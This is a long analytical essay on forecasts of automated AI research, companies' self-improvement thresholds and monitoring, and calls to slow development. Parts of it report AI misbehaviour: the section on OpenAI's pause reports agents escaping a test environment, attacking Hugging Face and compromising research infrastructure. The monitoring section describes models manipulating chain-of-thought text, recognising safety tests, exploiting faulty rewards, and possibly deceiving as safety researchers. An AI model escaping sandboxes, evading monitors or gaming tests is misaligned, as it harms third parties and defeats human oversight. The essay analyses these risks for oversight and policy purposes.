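The group's favourite method projects coding uplift forward. Uplift is how many times faster software engineers work with AI. The simple version, explained in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), assumes that the extra speed (uplift minus 1) doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2x, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20x. On those estimates, the extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

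This date depends heavily on the doubling time. If uplift was really 1.5x in August, the date would be only five months later, but if the doubling time is ten months, it would be early 2030. After a correction for an unusually strong model, Anthropic's staff surveys suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time partly because colleagues thought progress was slower.

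The group also extrapolated METR's time horizons and the revenue of leading AI companies, and got similar dates for an Automated Coder. It found this somewhat encouraging, but acknowledged that its members may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views.

The authors' own forecasts still differed by more than two years. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. He expected later dates than the model gave because the model might contain unknown mistakes and training data might run short.

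### What changed in November

METR then estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The AI Futures Project interprets this as a 1.7x speedup from AI alone. In August, the chance of a speedup that large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three. The group responded with several new forecasts.

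| Method | What it extends or assumes | When a SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace of progress, with no further speedup from automation | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Exponential growth in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's ratings of its own research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | The growing effect of each extra point on software research | July or December 2027 |
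| Tom Davidson's simple model | A software intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, filtered | Simulated futures that match a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

These six methods agree more closely than one would expect from independent sources, but most rely on the same few inputs: Anthropic's staff surveys, its ratings of its own work or METR's assessment of its pace. If METR's estimate is too high, several of the dates will be too early.

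Filtering the full model keeps only the few simulated futures in which AI sped up research unusually early, and follows those forward. This works if the model is sound and only its settings were wrong. But if the model leaves out something important, the remaining futures may match November's figure for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of their earlier error but reached no firm conclusion.

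The forecasts have changed a lot since August, when Kokotajlo put the chance of a SAR before 2029 at 50% and Lifland did not expect even an Automated Coder until 2030. The group now also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. It wants the industry to pause and says it published quickly because it considers the matter urgent.

Others are more cautious about 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a SAR that year somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Still, if there is no attempt to slow down, he would be surprised if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that Paul Christiano, whose 2018 essay argued for a gradual transition, now expects very rapid progress very soon and wants a pause. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify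 SWE tasks* puts the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from about 15%.

According to Toner and colleagues, OpenAI aims to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The company's own success rates give a rough idea of how hard that is. Between March and October, its agents' unaided success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%, which means the odds of success grew about 3.6-fold. If the odds keep growing at that rate, agents will complete about 92% of such tasks by March 2028. But if a project consists of 20 such tasks in a row and nobody corrects the agent's mistakes, it would succeed only about a fifth of the time. An automated researcher would also have to notice and repair its own errors, and choose the tasks in the first place.

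### How the group's earlier forecasts have held up

The group is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025). The scenario describes AI taking over coding and then AI research, and reaching superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, the transition from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They revised the figure to about 75% in July as more data came in, and in August the group gave a range of 70–90%.

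The accuracy of individual predictions varied a lot. The scenario predicted that the best score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

The prediction most relevant to self-improvement was much too high. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that AI's uplift to research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted by then, and that benchmark scores and data centre construction had raised the average. Yet by November 2026 the group put the AI-driven speedup five months ahead of the scenario. Uplift may have risen very quickly in 2026, or the earlier estimates may have been too low.

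The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also moved in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December, put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the August update moved it earlier again. Revising a forecast in response to new evidence is reasonable, but revisions this large are a good reason not to plan around a single year.

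Kokotajlo's longer record on technical predictions is encouraging. His earlier essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Nardo (2026) reviews in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, correctly predicted that chatbots would learn to write notes to themselves and then become agents. Most of its political and cultural predictions failed. Whether companies or governments will slow AI development is also a political question, and the group's 2027 forecast assumes that they won't.

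### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier AI companies, four had done so previously, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Field and colleagues had invited 182 people, whom they chose from relevant papers and workshops or through personal contacts, so the sample probably favours people who already took the subject seriously.

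Seventeen participants described a similar path, in which AI first speeds up programming, then handles parts of a project under human direction, and eventually runs the whole research cycle. Only two clearly rejected the idea of recursive self-improvement, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven participants mentioned compute as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.

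Fifteen people distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and many expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. A doctoral student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, but models tend to learn what is typical.

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automation through steady improvement. Academics more often expected obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough, although one professor saw nothing to prevent AI from doing a doctoral student's work. Participants explained the divide partly by experience, since company staff had watched earlier objections to AI fail and academics remembered decades of broken promises. Some also pointed out that companies have a financial incentive to exaggerate, and that academics who believe in rapid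 progress tend to leave for the companies.

One of the predictions can already be checked. A company researcher expected time horizons to double about every four months and thought that reaching 40 hours might take five more doublings, which implied spring 2027. GPT-6 Astra reached about a working week in autumn 2026, so even this optimistic forecast was slightly too cautious for well-specified tasks. The forecast did not cover the ability to choose good research ideas, about which the academics had the strongest doubts.

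### The case for slower change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on 10 November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones. If they are right, the trends that most forecasters extend will reach their milestones well before AI can run a research programme.

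Their main evidence is the six-day experiment in which expert reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers. This supports the claim that the gap is wide, but it isn't evidence that the gap is growing, because that would require repeated tests of both kinds of task.

By contrast, the AI Futures Project cites preliminary tests by P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste. However, those tests used verifiable tasks, so the result is compatible with the chasm that Kapoor and colleagues describe.

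They also argue that the pace of social change depends more on people and organizations than on what AI can do. For example, AI might find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and companies changed how they test drugs. Narayanan and Kapoor first set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi also reject the idea of a coming singularity, and doubt that artificial general intelligence could lead to organizations that run without people.

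This argument is stronger for hospitals than for AI companies. An AI company's staff already know the models well, can adapt them to their own work, and don't need a regulator's approval for each experiment. But AI companies have internal politics. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in a policy newsletter, describes how a researcher with a new idea has to win over colleagues and persuade managers to provide compute. Choosing between projects means settling disagreements about strategy, which the essay predicts will be much harder to automate than coding.

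The same essay expects substantial automation soon but doubts that it will bring a proportional gain. Suppose better methods improve efficiency fourfold a year. If gains grew in proportion to the number of researchers, ten times as many researchers would bring a 40-fold improvement a year. But human researchers may already be finding most of the practical gains, in which case the improvement might rise only to eightfold, or even just 4.8-fold. Measured in doublings a year, software progress would then be 1.5 or 1.13 times as fast.

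Some people close to the field have also expected full automation to take longer. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the timeline for *AI 2027*, predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the project's other forecasters expected. It also quotes Andrej Karpathy, who was asked in October 2025 what was holding coding agents back and answered, "Actually making it work." Karpathy has sounded more optimistic since releasing autoresearch five months later. Among economists, Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts with slowdowns in between.

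### Why new evidence may not settle the dispute

At the July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), participants often talked past one another because they imagined automation differently. Toner and colleagues describe four models:

- **Explosion.** AI first makes research perhaps 20% more productive, then 10, 100 and 1,000 times as productive, as it takes over more tasks and overcomes each bottleneck.
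- **Fizzle.** AI does more and more of the research, but the discoveries are too small to keep improvement compounding.
- **Amdahl's law.** The tasks that people still have to do set the pace.
- **Expanding pie.** Progress may be fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

People can keep believing any of these models when the evidence seems to go against it. In 2025, for instance, AI was bad at operating a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could call this a sign of limited general intelligence, while an optimist could blame the software connecting the model to the computer and expect a quick fix. If AI automates more tasks each year, an optimist sees acceleration, but a sceptic can answer that these are the tasks easiest to describe and check, and that they will soon run out.

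The workshop report ranks research work by level, from engineering through experiments and ideas to strategy. It identifies benchmarks for the first two levels but none for the others. AI could therefore improve quickly on every available benchmark without anyone knowing how close it was to the highest level. According to the report, clear evidence about the highest levels is likely to appear only shortly before full automation, if that happens at all.

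### The outlook for each task

The forecasts above concern whole jobs or the whole research process, so applying them to individual tasks takes some guesswork. The next table rates each task on Epoch AI's scale, from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full automation), and marks inferences with a dagger (†). The slower column assumes that AI keeps improving at work that can be checked quickly but still needs people for open-ended judgement. The faster column assumes that a SAR arrives by about 2028. A SAR could by definition do every task, so the entries in this column differ mainly in what work people might choose to keep doing themselves.

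| Task | What AI does today | What is missing | 2030, slower forecasts | 2030, faster forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code optimization | Finds faster kernels and training code | More room for improvement in code that experts have already tuned | Level 5 for separate routines† | Level 5 for whole systems† |
| Hyperparameter tuning | Runs hundreds of small experiments unattended | Assurance that all the best settings work in the largest runs | Level 5 for small models; people approve settings for large ones† | Level 5 at every size† |
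| Run monitoring | Completes 79% of delegated tasks unaided at OpenAI | Reliable responses to rare faults† | Level 4; people decide whether to stop an expensive run† | Level 5† |
| Infrastructure and serving | Completes 25% of delegated serving-code tasks unaided at OpenAI | Reliability in large, complicated systems† | Level 4 for routine changes, level 3 for major ones† | Level 5† |
| Data curation | Filters and rewrites web text, and builds practice tasks | A way to find the examples that cause a bad trait | Level 4; people decide what the data should teach† | Level 5; people set broad aims† |
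| Architecture search | Improves existing designs in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters | Tests at frontier scale | Level 4 for small models; people choose which designs get large runs† | Level 5, but large runs still take time† |
| Experiment analysis | Often corrects a researcher's wrong turn but rarely improves on a good choice | The ability to recognize when an approach needs replacing | Level 3† | Level 5† |
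| Reward design | Writes scoring code, rubrics and environments | Reliable detection of cheating | Level 3; people decide what counts as cheating† | Level 5; people may audit the results† |
| Choice of direction | Contributes some ideas, but people set priorities | Evidence that AI can choose worthwhile projects | Level 2† | Level 5 in ability; people may keep the final decision† |

The rows run roughly from the tasks that are easiest to check to the hardest. A timer can measure a kernel's speed in seconds, and a small tuning experiment takes minutes. A warning about a training run usually proves right or wrong within hours or days. A change to serving code can pass every test and still fail weeks later under real traffic. A lab has to train a model, and eventually a large one, to judge a dataset or an architecture. Checking an interpretation of an experiment may take another experiment or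 an expert's time. A model trained on a faulty reward can appear to succeed until someone notices that it is exploiting the flaw, and it may take years to find out whether a research direction was good.

Quick automated checks help partly because they let an agent be useful even if it usually fails. If an agent succeeds at a task one time in ten, 22 independent attempts give it a 90% chance of at least one success, and a program can pick out the successful attempt. Without such a check, a person has to examine all 22. The same checks can serve as training rewards.

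How much harm a mistake can do also matters, which helps explain why data curation is further along than its place in the table suggests. A filter that misjudges a few thousand web pages does little harm, but one bad change to serving code can take a product offline.

The slower and faster forecasts barely differ on the first few rows and differ most on the last three, where AI would have to recognize a failed approach, a misleading reward or a poor research direction without a quick test. A company's leaders could also keep choosing the research direction themselves after AI had become better at it, because they want to decide what kind of AI the company builds.

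## How could one tell partial automation from the start of a fast takeoff?

A fast takeoff would probably begin at a company where people still do part of the research. Its first months would look like ordinary partial automation, because labour uplift rises in both cases.

Suppose two companies each need nine months to produce a new model. Staff spend six months on research and engineering, and training takes another three. Each new model doubles the speed of the staff's work. At company A, training always takes three months. At company B, AI also shortens training from the third model onwards, so each model takes two-thirds as long as the one before.

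| Model | Company A (months) | Company B (months) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 9 |
| Second | 6 | 6 |
| Third | 4.5 | 4 |
| Fourth | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Fifth | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Sixth | 3.2 | 1.2 |

The two companies finish their first two models at the same time and their third models two weeks apart. Company A then levels off at about one model every three months, while company B keeps accelerating. Surveys of labour uplift would not distinguish the two, because the staff's work speeds up equally at both. Real surveys are also rough. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's figure of 12x comes from Slack polls that employees answered with emoji. METR treated the figure as very loose evidence.

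### Signs that would separate the two

The most direct sign of a takeoff would be progress that keeps accelerating while the company's computing power stays the same, because that would mean the acceleration had become self-sustaining. A single speedup is not enough, because company A also speeds up at first. No frontier company holds its computing power constant, so an analyst has to estimate how much progress came from extra chips and subtract it.

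That calculation requires records that only the company has. METR saw many of them at Anthropic but could not publish them. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena the company, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. A subpoena could let legislators see evidence that the public cannot.

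A takeoff would also require AI to choose research goals, because otherwise people would continue to limit the pace. The overall share of work that AI leads is a poor guide to this, since at Anthropic it could climb from 26% to well over half through programming and monitoring alone. Benjamin Todd extrapolated the company's ratings and found that Claude would lead its research by mid-2027 and might be close to full automation by the end of that year, assuming the trend continues through the tasks that have resisted AI so far. Staff would notice first if AI began to set goals, because they know who proposes the projects. Outsiders need figures for each kind of task, like those OpenAI has published for its agents. OpenAI thinks governments should require all such companies, including itself, to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

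Outsiders can more easily check whether gains spread beyond well-specified tasks, because they can test released models. If AI kept improving at programming but not at open-ended research, the loop would probably still need people. METR (2026) had ten working days to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, using five tasks that included a low-budget contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research from then on, and whether AI had already dramatically sped it up while the company was developing the model. Model tests mainly help answer the first question, and the second also requires evidence from inside the company.

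Finally, the gap between unreleased and public models might grow. If a company always releases its models three months after its staff start using them, its public models are three months of progress behind. If progress becomes twice as fast, the same delay covers what would have taken six months at the old pace, and if it becomes ten times as fast, two and a half years. METR therefore dated Anthropic's unreleased models by when most employees could use them, though it did not test those models. A growing gap would not prove that a takeoff had begun, because a company may also hold a model back for safety or because it costs too much to serve.

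### The companies' thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of voluntary safety commitments, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 sets two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
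- The cause is plausibly AI's automation of that research, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Both companies in the example would pass this threshold with their third model. Passing it gives an early warning but cannot show whether the loop will level off.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much, compared with 2024, as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The research intern that OpenAI announced in September 2026 sounds close to this. A model reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

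The fivefold test would distinguish the two companies in the example, because company A never exceeds three times its original pace. But company B would not meet the test until its fifth model, after almost two years. In theory, company B's infinite series of models would take only 27 months in total, so less than four months would remain, and OpenAI would still have to wait to see whether the pace lasted.

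The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. AI reaches the lower level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. It reaches the higher level when it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost. The lower level resembles Anthropic's threshold but leaves much more room for interpretation, because it doesn't specify how much faster progress must be.

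### Anthropic approaches its own threshold

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. Later evidence persuaded METR, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field. METR also criticized Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up AI research substantially before fully automating it.

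That possibility had become central by August, when Anthropic estimated in its risk report that the speedup was less than twofold. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document, the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently, because its best task-based tests had become too easy for its models. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, although it thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

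Anthropic later told investors, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, having read the policy and METR's public assessment of the company's pace, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's central estimate supports Cotra's view, but its range of 1.3x to 3x includes values above and below the threshold. A company and an outsider can therefore disagree in good faith about whether the company has crossed a threshold.

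In its prospectus, Anthropic also told investors that it needs the loop to strengthen, a development that its safety policy treats as a warning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that "closing the loop" is the core of the company's business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

### What people can still check and stop

In a partial loop, people can find out that something has gone wrong and stop it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's arrangements for this. Automated systems monitor its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing, and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within the next 30 minutes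 that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the activity being monitored.

A response time of about an hour is useful only if the monitors notice the problem. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates that 10,000 agents working around the clock could write about ten thousand times as much as 1,000 full-time researchers could read. Lermen also expects people to check less carefully once the first few results turn out to be right.

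One of the main monitoring methods is also becoming less reliable. Companies look for signs of bad intentions in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warns that models are getting better at manipulating this text and at solving problems without writing out their reasoning.

Partial automation can also create danger by speeding up capabilities more than alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Lermen argues that capabilities are easier to automate because they are easier to measure. A program can check whether code works, but there is no comparable test for whether a model is honest when nobody is watching. Models may also behave better if they recognize a safety test. Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity found signs of such recognition in 29% of test transcripts,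 although the model mentioned it in only about 1%. Cheating can inflate capability scores too, but users will soon notice if a model programs poorly, while a hidden bad motive may not show for a long time.

Suppose AI makes capability research six times as productive and safety research twice as productive. To keep the output of the two in the same proportion as before, a company would have to triple its ratio of safety researchers to capability researchers. A partial loop leaves time to do this but does not ensure that a company will.

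OpenAI hopes that automation will also help safety, because an automated AI researcher could work on alignment. Anthropic's agents reduced bad behaviour in small models, which supports this hope, but mainly for problems that people already know how to measure. This result is much weaker evidence about deception that tests miss, and an automated safety researcher might itself be deceptive. OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely and can't assume alignment will keep up.

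### Where the compute went when OpenAI paused

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service in which models run code during training. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Other research continued, and until 6 August most of its experiments on Astra-class models were meant to test the new safeguards. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work into the more secure environments first.

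On 7 August OpenAI found early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted the model further. Over the next week, in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by about 2%.

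OpenAI concludes that when a company restricts one use of compute, the compute moves to other uses. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* concludes instead that the restriction achieved little, even inside a company that wanted it to work. That is too harsh if the aim was to contain one dangerous model, since work on that model fell sharply. But the restriction was a weak way to slow AI progress, because researchers can test ideas on other models and later use them in the restricted one.

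### The calls to slow down

In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. The signatories include Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (Fortune, 2026). In September Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and listed AI's growing role in building its successors as his first concern. Pachocki wrote in an essay that month, *An Alien Mind*, that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, which he wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce.

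Critics of the July statement accused the signatories of virtue signalling, seeking rules that would protect their own companies, and being naive about China. They also asked why companies needed Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. The AI Daily Brief says all these criticisms have merit, but still finds the debate encouraging.

The last objection has the most evidence behind it. OpenAI's pause shows that a company can stop some of its work without a law, yet OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra three days before Pachocki's essay appeared. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. The usual defence is that a company that slows down alone loses ground to less careful rivals. That risk is a reason to want common rules, and the concern about China is a reason to make them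 international. But a company could still accept a short delay by itself when its safeguards are not ready, as OpenAI did.

Pachocki also sees a reason to continue. He says the strongest argument he knows for quickly training much smarter models is the need for defences against other AI, but that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Kahn calls this reasoning circular because its remedy for the danger of powerful AI is more powerful AI. A company could, without contradicting itself, build such defences and train its models more slowly than it is able to, but it would have to decide how much slower is safe.
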